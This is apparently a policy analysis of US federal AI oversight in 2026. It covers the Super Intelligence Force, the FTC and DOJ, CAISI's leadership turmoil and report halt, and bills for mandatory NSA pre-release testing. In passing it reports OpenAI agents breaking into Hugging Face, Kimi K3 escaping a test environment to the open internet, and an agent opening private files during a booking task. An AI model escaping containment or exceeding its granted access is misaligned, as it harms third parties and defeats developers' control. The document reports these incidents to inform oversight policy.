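In September, Trump promised to create an AI force modeled on the Space Force and to name a "czar" to coordinate federal AI work. On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force (SIF) in a social media post and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. The SIF is a committee of officials who already have other jobs, whereas the Space Force is a military branch that Congress created in 2019 and funds.

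Trump does not appear to have issued an executive order, memorandum or charter to establish the task force, so its mandate is known only from his post and press reports. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* quotes the post, in which Trump told the task force to protect Americans' interests and to coordinate federal work so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". The task force is also to handle the government's dealings with consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) adds critical infrastructure providers and AI companies to that list.

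Most accounts name four leaders:

| Leader | Office | Relevant powers of that office |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of National Intelligence | Heads the intelligence agencies as a group, including the NSA |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | Investigates deception and unfair competition |
| Emil Michael | Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering | Directs military technology research |
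| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Oversees federal hiring |

Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. Both versions can be right if four officials lead the force and others belong to it. Bessent's membership would be important because the Treasury leads the Gold Eagle clearinghouse for software flaws and is one of the three departments that wrote the voluntary framework. None of the six runs the Commerce Department, which houses the testing institute, or the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA.

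Clayton is a lawyer who chaired the SEC in Trump's first term, later led the federal prosecutors in Manhattan, and became intelligence director in August. He has no background in the technology industry, but he knows how to investigate companies and what auditors can and cannot catch, which is useful for an arrangement built on audits. In public he emphasized competition, telling the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" and that a country in the lead could deal with the dangers better. That may be true of threats from adversaries, but it is less convincing for agents that escape their developers, because companies hurrying to stay ahead have less time to check their containment.

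The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and to recommend what role the federal government should play. Counted from the announcement, that period ends on 1 February 2027, the day after the last of the Accord's new deadlines, so the force could consider whether the companies had met them. It is unclear whether the report will be made public. The force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026).

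STL.News, citing Reuters, also reports that the task force is to review how people currently report AI-related hacks, breaches and other incidents, and to consider how the government could respond better under its existing authority. This part of the assignment bears most directly on the gap in the Accord. The task force could recommend, for example, that every company send one federal office a short notice within days of an agent entering an outside system. These notices would be voluntary unless a statute required them or an agency already had the power to do so. The Defense Production Act, which Biden's officials used to obtain reports from developers, might provide that power.

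The lack of a founding document limits the SIF in other ways. An executive order would have given each agency written tasks and dates, as Executive Order 14409 did, and reporters could have checked them. Companies would also have known which requests had legal authority. Instead, a company that receives a question from the SIF has to work out whether the question comes from a coordinating committee, which it can refuse, or from an official such as Ferguson, whose agency can compel an answer.

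### The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission

The Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force with a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. According to the law firm Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force organizes the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI, prevents its offices from interfering with each other, recommends which cases to prioritize and serves as its main contact with the SIF. It also takes over the AI Litigation Task Force's work against state AI laws.

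The task force mainly targets those who misuse AI, such as foreign governments, international criminal groups and companies engaged in fraud. In the memorandum, the department described its purpose as protecting American leadership in AI and asked for advice on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". Developers whose agents escape are therefore not an obvious priority, although the list of tasks does not exempt them.

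The task force's guidance could affect how companies treat the Accord. It is to cover prosecuting unlawful conduct involving AI and evaluating companies' "compliance measures". Federal prosecutors already consider whether a company had a serious compliance program when they decide whether to charge it. The guidance may not address the Accord at all, but if it gave credit for a working audit and an active board committee, companies would have a practical reason to follow the Accord carefully, even though breaking it carries no penalty.

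The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had begun looking at the AI companies before the SIF existed. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September, the day after the signing, that the agency was conducting an industry-wide investigation that included Anthropic and OpenAI, and Axios reported that the work had been under way for weeks. Crowell & Moring listed the FTC, the SEC, state attorneys general and congressional committees among the bodies that were investigating alleged harms from AI more aggressively.

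Unlike an audit under the Accord, an FTC investigation can compel a company to produce documents and sworn answers. A company may limit what its own auditor sees, but it must obey a lawful FTC demand or fight it in court. In the case of the software supplier's server, investigators could demand every record of an agent reaching an outside system, including the alert that the engineer closed. The FTC normally keeps such material confidential, so the public might not learn what happened, but at least one federal agency would.

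The commission can ask questions about more conduct than it can take legal action against. To bring a case, it would generally have to show that a company deceived people or treated them or its competitors unfairly, and an agent's escape would not prove that by itself. The Accord may help the commission show deception. If a company advertised that an independent auditor had approved its controls when it had hired no auditor, that would be an ordinary case of deception. A case against a company that merely signed the Accord and then moved slowly would be much harder to prove, because most of the Accord's promises are too general to be clearly false.

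Ferguson's two roles also conflict somewhat. As chairman he oversees an investigation of the leading American developers, and as a leader of the SIF he is supposed to keep those developers ahead of foreign rivals. He could use what his investigators learn to write better recommendations on incident reporting, if confidentiality rules allow. But he might hesitate to bring a damaging case against a company whose success the president wants.

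Because the FTC enforces competition law, the Accord carries some legal risk for the six companies, which are to meet regularly and set standards together. Competitors in many industries do this lawfully, but an agreement to release products later or more slowly is riskier. Crowell & Moring warned that the meetings could raise antitrust concerns, and noted that private plaintiffs had already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to "pace" development. The companies can reduce the risk by discussing only how they test and contain models and letting each company decide alone when to release one. But they could not then use the Accord to agree on the slowdown that Amodei had called for.

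## CAISI in 2026: changes of director, an end to published reports and ties to the White House

CAISI, which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, had already had a difficult year when six companies promised in the Accord to hire outside auditors. It lost two directors between April and July 2026, and in June administration officials reportedly told its staff to stop issuing public reports. By November, some of them reportedly answered to the White House.

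### Two directors in three months

In April the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct CAISI. Within days it replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science during Trump's first term.

Accounts differ on who dropped Burns and when. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Commerce changed its plan while Burns was still being hired. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the White House abruptly asked him to resign when he was days into the job. Some officials, speaking anonymously, blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic.

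Burns would have overseen tests of products made by two of his former employers, which was a fair objection to him. Officials could have addressed it by having someone else sign off on those tests. Most people who have worked on frontier models learned to do so at a handful of companies, so a director with no ties to those companies is likely to know less about how developers build and test models.

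On 20 July a Commerce spokesperson, Benno Kass, confirmed to Axios that Fall was resigning after about three months as director. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, called it a delicate moment for federal technology policy. It became more delicate the next day, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head of the center while continuing to run NIST. The center still had no permanent director on 8 November.

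### The June halt to public reports

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. The story, which also ran in the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relied on unnamed "people familiar with the matter" and named only one of the officials, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, but praised Cairncross's work and said the whole administration was cooperating closely.

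CAISI kept evaluating models internally. While officials were completing the order, the White House also told CAISI to take down its May announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to the same people. Some officials saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more control over testing.

A short pause in publishing would have been reasonable, because the order had just created a classified testing process and agencies needed time to decide which results the public could safely see. That does not explain the removal of the May announcement, which contained no test results.

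The halt mostly affected what the public could learn about Chinese models, the main subjects of CAISI's reports since 2025.

CAISI still published an assessment of GLM-5.2 in mid-July and a joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI on 23 July. The joint assessment included results for American models with their safeguards turned off. The leading ones averaged 76.2 percent on ExploitBench, the browser-attack test, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Officials were therefore not keeping all evidence of American models' hacking ability secret. They may have made an exception for reports on foreign models, or relaxed the halt after a few weeks.

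The Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published on 8 November, says the center "has stopped publishing its research". That is too broad for the whole period since June, because the center published two model assessments in July. It also asked for comments on draft guidance in November. The claim fits the autumn better, since no further model assessment appears to have come out between late July and the article.

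### Letters from Congress

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, raised the matter of the missing reports in June, earlier than the August date the Associated Press gives for Congress's questions. In a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, he asked them to let CAISI continue its work and to allow publication "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that businesses used CAISI's findings on DeepSeek's security flaws to avoid unsafe products, and that outside researchers built on its work. He sent copies to Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the director of the NSA, among others.

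Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August and requested answers by 1 September. He asked why the directors had left, why the company announcement had been removed and why reports had been blocked. He also cited a researcher's finding that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet, and asked how Commerce would prevent similar incidents with future Chinese models.

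In one question in his letter, Khanna cited reports that the White House had ousted both Burns and Fall. Elsewhere in the letter, he wrote that Fall had resigned, which is also what Commerce said. The claim that Fall was forced out is therefore much weaker than the same claim about Burns.

Khanna was most concerned that CAISI had stopped publishing results on Chinese propaganda and censorship, which its 2025 evaluations of DeepSeek and Kimi models had included. The June halt may not be the reason, because CAISI's benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, already covered only technical subjects. The Action Plan also calls for CAISI to publish such evaluations only "as appropriate", so officials can decide not to publish them.

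Lutnick does not appear to have answered Khanna publicly. On 16 October Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained that Commerce had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026). She demanded a response by 6 November. Her announcement does not mention the testing center, but it suggests that Khanna's treatment was not unusual. House members in the minority cannot issue subpoenas on their own, so Lutnick risked little by ignoring them.

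### A new name and new managers

The center's new name, CAISSI, was in use by 12 October, when it appeared in a Reuters report, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The center was probably renamed because of Trump's order of 29 September, which told agencies to replace "AI" with "SI". Under the order, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old term in any applicable setting. The new name also puts innovation before standards. Lutnick gave the center a new list of tasks when it was renamed in 2025, but no similar list appears to have accompanied this change.

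A change in who managed the center mattered more. The Reuters report summarized a story in The Information, a technology news site, and the Associated Press published a second account four weeks later.

| | CNA, 12 October | Associated Press, 8 November |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | An unnamed White House official and an unnamed senior Commerce official | Two unnamed former government officials |
| Who is affected | Three senior CAISSI officials, not named | CAISSI officials, number not given |
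| Whom they report to | Kratsios and Cairncross | "An office of the White House", not named |
| The arrangement | A planned move to the White House | A request to report there informally |
| White House response | Reuters could not immediately reach it | It did not answer specific questions about CAISSI |

The two accounts probably describe the same change, and the Associated Press may have heard about it after officials had begun to carry it out. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources, but serving officials gave The Information its details, including a reason for the change. The White House official said that poor coordination with Commerce had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to the White House's decisions on AI.

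According to the Commerce official, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center about six months earlier, which would have been around April. If that is right, Cairncross was already helping to manage CAISI when he told it to stop publishing.

In a general statement to the Associated Press, the White House said that Trump had formally established the Super Intelligence Force and asked his science and technology advisers for a report on risks. The statement did not say whether the White House could change or withhold CAISSI's findings, when regular publication would resume or who would become director.

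### Ten million dollars a year

CAISI received $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Its workload had grown in that time. The Action Plan alone mentioned it in 17 recommendations, and it had agreements with five developers, up from two.

The Associated Press put the center's budget at about one-eighth of the UK AI Security Institute's, which implies the British institute gets roughly $80 million a year. The article did not give the British figure or compare what the two budgets cover. The American center can borrow expertise from the Departments of Defense and Energy through the task force it chairs, so the gap in testing ability may be smaller than the gap in money. The gap is still very large for a country with most of the leading developers.

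The Associated Press called the center "tiny" and mentioned departures, but gave no staff numbers. At a rough assumed cost of $250,000 a year per specialist, including benefits and office costs, $10 million would pay for 40 specialists and leave nothing for computers, while $80 million would pay for 320.

Salaries probably limit the center more than computing does. When the two institutes tested Kimi K3 in a simulated company network, each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, so a full test of ten attempts could use a billion. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, that would cost at most $10,000, about the same as two weeks of one specialist's time at the rate above. Designing the network, running the test properly and working out why a model failed take much more specialist time than that.

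Kratsios made a similar point at a House hearing on 22 July. He told Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that the experts the government needs could easily earn more in private companies. He wanted an organization that could attract them for limited "tours of duty" and agreed that CAISI needed more resources.

Obernolte had sponsored a bill, H.R. 9363, to establish CAISI in law with $20 million a year. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June. Obernolte thought the center would eventually need closer to $100 million. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the center would require. Lofgren said she would have supported the amendment.

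The bill does not appear to have become law by early December. Even if it passes, the center may not get $20 million, because bills from this committee normally only authorize spending, and Congress must then provide the money in a separate law. Passing the bill would still be useful, because a commerce secretary could not abolish a center that Congress had established. Congress would have to add provisions to the bill to protect publication or keep the White House from directing the staff.

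OpenAI also called for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities, in a policy document released in early June. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, told reporters that the unit could carry out sophisticated tests and already had relationships with the leading companies. OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, because the likely alternative was testing led by security agencies. Analysts thought this might slow the release of models the agencies considered risky. But OpenAI's request that Congress give CAISI more money suggests that it was not trying to avoid scrutiny altogether.

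### Influence or political control

Supporters of closer ties to the White House argue that they could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. CAISI needs more influence, since the Wilson Center found no public evidence of how agencies had used CAISI's evaluations. If CAISI staff discovered, a week before launch, that a model could take over hospital networks, a warning sent through NIST and then the Commerce Secretary might take days to reach someone who can coordinate a response. A CAISI official who reports to Cairncross could tell him that afternoon, and he could bring in CISA and the NSA.

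Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicize these decisions and alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in charge. In the hospital example, the official who can act on the warning could also decide that it would embarrass a company the president likes. An informal reporting line might leave no record of that decision.

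Events since April mostly support the critics on control. If the unnamed sources are right, the White House removed one director because of where he used to work, stopped most public reports and ordered the center to take down an announcement. In return, Kratsios publicly supported more resources for the center, but it received no additional money that year.

The critics' point about deference to industry is weaker. OpenAI wanted to preserve CAISI's powers, while Cairncross, who reportedly ordered the halt, wanted security to count for more in testing. No evidence has emerged so far that anyone changed a result. The documented problem is that officials decide which results the public sees and do not explain their choices.

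### A civilian tester alongside the NSA

In Executive Order 14409, Trump told Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability and to set the threshold for covered frontier models. Some administration officials complained in June that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. If the NSA can test a model's hacking ability with classified tools, one could argue for closing CAISI's civilian cyber program, because both agencies need the same scarce specialists and every additional tester with access to an unreleased model creates another opportunity for someone to steal it. Trump's June national security memorandum assigns work on AI threats to security officials and leaves CAISI out.

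Budd's letter makes the best case for involving both the NSA and CAISI. He called the NSA's cyber expertise "critical" and supported its role, but argued that CAISI helps companies and independent researchers understand the models, which a secretive agency is poorly placed to do. He also read the order as letting the NSA director decide when to share classified test results with developers and researchers. If he is right, people outside the government have even more need for another source of information.

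The order's classified process also covers only cyber abilities, while CAISI has tested whether models can help with biological weapons and how easily attackers can hijack them. If the government dropped CAISI as a civilian tester, no other agency would be an obvious choice to take over those subjects. The argument for a second tester is weaker for cyber abilities. The NSA could run the tests that need secret attack methods and leave CAISI the ones that use public flaws, whose results companies can act on.

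That division works only if CAISI can share what it finds. Its main advantage over the NSA in cyber testing is that, as a civilian agency, it can publish its results and discuss them with outside researchers. Without publication, its cyber work would look much more like a smaller version of the NSA's. CNA reported in October that CAISI has a role in the administration's framework for testing models before release, so officials had evidently not judged the center redundant.

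### What government tests add to hired evaluators

By autumn the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were promoting independent evaluation firms, and the Accord called for each signatory to hire an outside auditor or evaluator. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked the Associated Press what role that left for government testing.

Evaluators hired by AI companies have practical advantages over government ones. A company can offer them pay that competes with its own salaries, while the government struggles to recruit. They can work beside the company's engineers for months and start during training, when a dangerous ability is easier to deal with than in the weeks before a launch. But the company can limit what they see and replace them if it dislikes their findings.

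Like a private auditor, CAISI depends on the developer's consent, so a company could limit access or refuse it entirely. But a company cannot replace CAISI with a more agreeable government tester, and the center's budget does not depend on winning the next contract. CAISI can also give several companies' models the same private test, which a firm working for one of them usually cannot do, and it can evaluate Chinese models whose developers have no reason to hire an American auditor.

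The Associated Press compared AI testing with car safety, where federal researchers crash cars into walls, publish the data and set national safety standards. CAISI has no power to set binding standards, and it publishes very little about unreleased American models. A buyer deciding between two of those models may therefore have to rely on what the companies and the firms they pay say about them.

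CAISI could also help hired evaluators do their work well. Sayash Kapoor, who researches how to test AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for judging whether an agent acts safely. In his example of an agent that books a flight, earlier methods would check only that the booking was correct, so they would miss a serious mistake along the way, such as the agent opening private files to find a passport number. Two auditors would reach opposite verdicts on this agent if one checked only the booking and the other read the full record of its actions.

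Nothing in the Accord prevents this. CAISI could publish a common method that specifies which records auditors should collect, how many attempts they should run and which actions count as failures. It could then repeat a sample of their tests to see whether it gets the same results. CAISI would need far fewer people for this than for testing every frontier model itself, so it could start on its existing budget.

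## The dispute over mandatory testing at the end of 2026

CAISSI and the evaluators that companies hire under the Accord can examine a model only if its developer agrees. On 10 November 2026, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, a House bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to the NSA before release. Democrats had won both chambers of Congress a week earlier, but Trump could still veto the bill, and his administration had opposed binding safety rules for AI.

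### The case for leaving it voluntary

Supporters of voluntary testing worry most about losing time to China. David Sacks argued in May that a federal review could slow American companies down. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said in June that the country should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China", as FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported. She was talking about state laws, but the same argument applies to a slow federal review. If the best Chinese model is about eight months behind, as CAISI estimated for DeepSeek V4 Pro in May, a 60-day wait before release uses up a quarter of the lead. Research is delayed less than release, because a developer can keep training its next model while officials examine the last one.

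Sacks also feared that a voluntary system would turn into a licensing system like the one for drugs. Large companies can tolerate such a system because they have lawyers, staff with security clearances and other products to sell while they wait. A start-up with one product and expenses of $10 million a month would spend $20 million during a 60-day review. It might also struggle to find anyone allowed to discuss the NSA's classified findings.

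Companies have their own reasons to care about safety, since a model that attacks a customer's network is hard to sell. A better argument against mandatory testing, because it does not depend on trusting anyone's motives, is that testers might learn less from it than they do now from voluntary testing. OpenAI fixed the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, and Anthropic gave testers internal documents and unprotected models. Engineers can be that open when admitting a weakness leads to a repair. If it could also delay a launch, the company's lawyers would want to review what engineers disclose. Congress could reduce this problem by keeping CAISSI's voluntary work separate from the NSA's formal reviews, but the two agencies would then have to agree on what CAISSI may share with the NSA.

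### The case for compulsion

Rep. Josh Gottheimer is the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee that oversees the NSA. On 2 June, the day Trump signed Executive Order 14409, he called it a step in the right direction but said that its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). In the same statement, he accepted that Anthropic's handling of Mythos showed responsible companies working with the government, but said that "we cannot trust that that will always be the norm."

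Under a voluntary system, a company can refuse testing outright. It can also offer testers a version with the safeguards left on, give them only three days, or read their findings and release the model on schedule anyway. A company may do any of these without bad intentions if it believes a competitor is about to launch. Dario Amodei made a related point in September, when he called for the industry to slow down. According to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, Anthropic could admit outside evaluators on its own, but the other parts of his plan needed the rest of the industry and foreign governments to act too.

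The strongest reason for mandatory testing is harm to third parties. In a hypothetical case, delaying a release by a month would cost a developer $100 million in sales but let it fix a flaw. Without the fix, there is a 2 percent chance that criminals use the model in attacks costing hospitals and other victims $10 billion. The expected damage is $200 million, so the country as a whole benefits from the delay. But if the developer expects to pay only a tenth of the damage, its expected loss is $20 million, and it does better by releasing the model without delay. This mismatch between private and public losses exists in practice. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in how OpenAI tested the agents that broke into its systems.

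Making developers pay for more of the damage could fix that mismatch. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has drafted the CLAIM Act, which would hold developers liable when their systems cause harm through conduct that would be unlawful for a person. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has introduced another liability bill. Liability leaves companies free to decide how to test, which should appeal to people who dislike licensing. But it works badly for the largest disasters, because a bankrupt company cannot pay for the damage and compensation cannot reverse harms such as an epidemic.

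### Companies, campaigners and the two parties

The White House science office said in June that it was not overseeing all new models. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reported that Trump restated his general view around the midterms, writing that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence (SI)". Yet his Commerce Department had used export controls in June to force two Anthropic models off the market. The administration is therefore willing to compel a company in a particular case, but it does not want a standing requirement for companies to submit models for testing.

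Anthropic has gone furthest toward compulsory rules. In June, Amodei called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, with protection against political favoritism. In October, Reuters and Politico reported on a bill that would create a limited version of that power, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that it highlighted proposals the company had made earlier in the year. According to Mehr News Agency's *تلاش آنتروپیک برای دخالت در قانونگذاری هوش مصنوعی*, an Iranian summary of those reports, developers would have to test frontier models, disclose the results and accept periodic examination by independent evaluators, whom companies could pay as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

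OpenAI endorsed the June order and that month asked for CAISI to be given more resources and responsibilities. In September Sam Altman committed the company to hosting embedded outside evaluators. These positions would fit either a voluntary or a mandatory system.

Meta more clearly appears to favor voluntary testing. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly lobbied Trump against the order in May, when it was already voluntary, and in September he praised the Accord as a significant step. Developers of open models have had less to object to because the administration's framework reportedly exempts them. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, their most prominent American ally, signed the Accord. A compulsory law without that exemption would give these developers much more to object to.

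Campaigners for tougher rules include people on the right. Steve Bannon and other conservatives asked for mandatory testing in May. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks. The AI Policy Network supports a narrower Republican bill on reporting incidents. Its president, Mark Beall, praised the bill for giving officials information about dangerous models "without dictating how companies innovate". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute opposes tougher rules and thinks even the voluntary framework amounts to licensing.

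Democrats agree on the need for rules but not on what they should be. The day after the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, wants an independent agency with enforcement powers like the Food and Drug Administration's. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, who is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, has proposed enforceable standards written by NIST, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. Republicans are divided too. Lawler co-sponsors the testing bill, while Representative Andrew Garbarino of New York, who speaks of giving "American innovators room to lead", prefers practical help for cyber defenders.

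### What the American AI Security Act would require

Gottheimer announced the bill on 18 September, nearly eight weeks before he and Lawler introduced it. MeriTalk published a detailed account of its terms after Gottheimer defended the idea at a Washington event on 17 November. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would write regulations for "covered foundation models", coordinating with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials. The table compares the bill with Trump's order.

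| | Executive Order 14409 | American AI Security Act, according to MeriTalk |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part | Voluntary | Compulsory for covered models |
| Dangers examined | Cyber abilities | Serious cyber threats, and help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons |
| Who writes the rules | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | Commerce, with Defense, the NSA and others |
| What the developer provides | Access on terms it accepts | Access for the NSA, and information on training, safety tests and deployment plans |
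| When | Before release to trusted partners | Before first release, and before deployment after a substantial modification |
| How long | Up to 30 days | 30 days, with a possible 30 more |
| After a bad result | Developer has no duty to act | Developer must generally carry out the NSA's recommendations |
| If the government is late | No effect on release | Developer may deploy |
| Who can end it | Any president | Congress |

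Suppose a developer submits a covered model on 1 March 2027. The NSA has until 31 March, or 30 April with the extension. Its testers find that a common jailbreak makes the model write working attacks on hospital software, and they recommend a stronger filter. Under the order, the developer could launch immediately without adding the filter, but under the bill it would generally have to add it first. If the NSA had not completed the process by 30 April, the developer could launch anyway.

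A company would normally have to follow the NSA's "recommendations" before it could sell its product, so the word understates their force. How strict the system would be in practice depends on what the NSA may recommend. If it can ask only for specific repairs, a developer always has a way to get its model released. If it can recommend that a model stay unreleased until the developer solves a problem nobody knows how to solve, the bill creates something very close to a license. Gottheimer said that the bill "isn’t about stopping AI or stifling innovation", which suggests that he has repairs in mind, but future officials would apply the statute's wording rather than his intentions.

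The provision on missed deadlines protects developers from an agency that delays its reviews, but it also creates a weakness. If the NSA had too few testers, models would pass by default, and an administration that disliked the law could defeat it by reviewing models slowly. Trump's appointees would run both Commerce and the NSA until January 2029. Commerce could also weaken the law through narrow regulations, unless Congress itself precisely defined the covered models.

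### Rival bills

Several other bills would impose duties on frontier developers without sending every covered model to a government tester.

| Bill | Sponsors | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down the most powerful systems |
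| AI Incident Reporting Act | Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Report dangerous abilities, security breaches and safety incidents to Commerce |
| S. 5601 | Jim Banks (Republican), Kirsten Gillibrand (Democrat) | Report security measures and incidents to the Pentagon, for its largest AI suppliers |

The FRONTIER Act is the closest rival. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it in July to put one part of their earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, into a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Licensed private bodies, which the bill calls independent verification organizations, would do the checking. *The FRONTIER Act* (US Congress, 2026) uses Biden's old threshold of 10^26 operations but counts fine-tuning as well as the original training, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tuned with another 2 × 10^25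 would exceed it. Otherwise the threshold has the same weakness as Biden's.

Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace a government review. He is clearly right about clearances, at least for tests that use secret attack methods. His point about capacity is less convincing, because private firms can pay salaries that the government cannot match.

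The bill linked to Anthropic also uses independent evaluators, but it specifies when the government could stop a model. An evaluator who found an immediate danger would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing the evaluation. Commerce could then ask a judge to halt the model if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from biological weapons, a cyberattack or the model getting around its developer's controls. These limits would protect companies from political favoritism much better than the Gottheimer bill would. The threshold is also so high that a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably not meet it.

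The remaining bills address problems that appear once a model is running. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a system capable of catastrophic harm, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Moran's own bill would give developers seven days to report an incident and Commerce 48 hours to pass the most serious ones on to leaders in Congress, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. That bill, the US Congress' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would have Commerce decide which capabilities make a model reportable.

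Banks and Gillibrand's bill would work through government purchasing. It would apply to companies that have or are seeking at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts, if they had spent $1 billion on AI research over three years or used a model from a company that had. These suppliers would have to report any acute national security risk within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*. Developers that sell nothing to the Pentagon, directly or through another supplier, would have no obligations under the bill.

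### Staff and deadlines

The NSA has more money and more cleared experts than CAISSI, which makes it the obvious choice for testing models' hacking ability. But Biden left biological and radiological weapons risks to other agencies, so the NSA would be a strange choice for testing those. It would have to borrow specialists from those agencies or hire its own.

None of the money under discussion is clearly meant for reviewing models. The Great American AI Act draft would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its budget, but the Gottheimer bill would give the reviews to a different agency. Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for CISA in the 2027 fiscal year, about $77 million more than in 2026. That money would help defend hospitals and utilities, which Gottheimer also wants, but would not pay for examining models.

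The number of reviews could grow quickly, because each substantial modification triggers a new one. A team that spends 30 days on each review can complete about 12 a year. Ten new models and 20 substantial modifications in a year would need at least three teams, and more in practice, because launches come in clusters. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the same month that Google announced Gemini 4 Argon.

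The same provision is awkward for developers who release often. A company that substantially modifies its model every six weeks would have a version under review for 30 of every 42 days. If the NSA took its extension each time, the next version would be ready before the last one had cleared. Commerce could reduce this problem by defining a substantial modification as one that measurably improves a dangerous ability, and by giving smaller updates a shorter check. But someone would have to measure the ability first, and if the developer did so, it would in effect decide whether it needs a review.

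A fixed period can also be too short for a model with surprising abilities. Testers who follow a model through training already know what to examine when the final version arrives, and can spend the 30 days confirming their earlier results. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September could do this early work. The information the bill requires about training and earlier safety tests would also help, though testers learn much less from reading a company's report than from watching the tests.

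### Open models and models still inside the company

Review before release suits American open-weight models well, because their developers cannot recall them afterwards. Modified copies are harder to regulate. Thousands of people may alter a published model, and the regulations would have to specify which of them, if any, count as developers who must submit their new versions. Although both start from the same files, a sensible rule would exempt a hobbyist and cover a company that spends heavily on making the model better at hacking.

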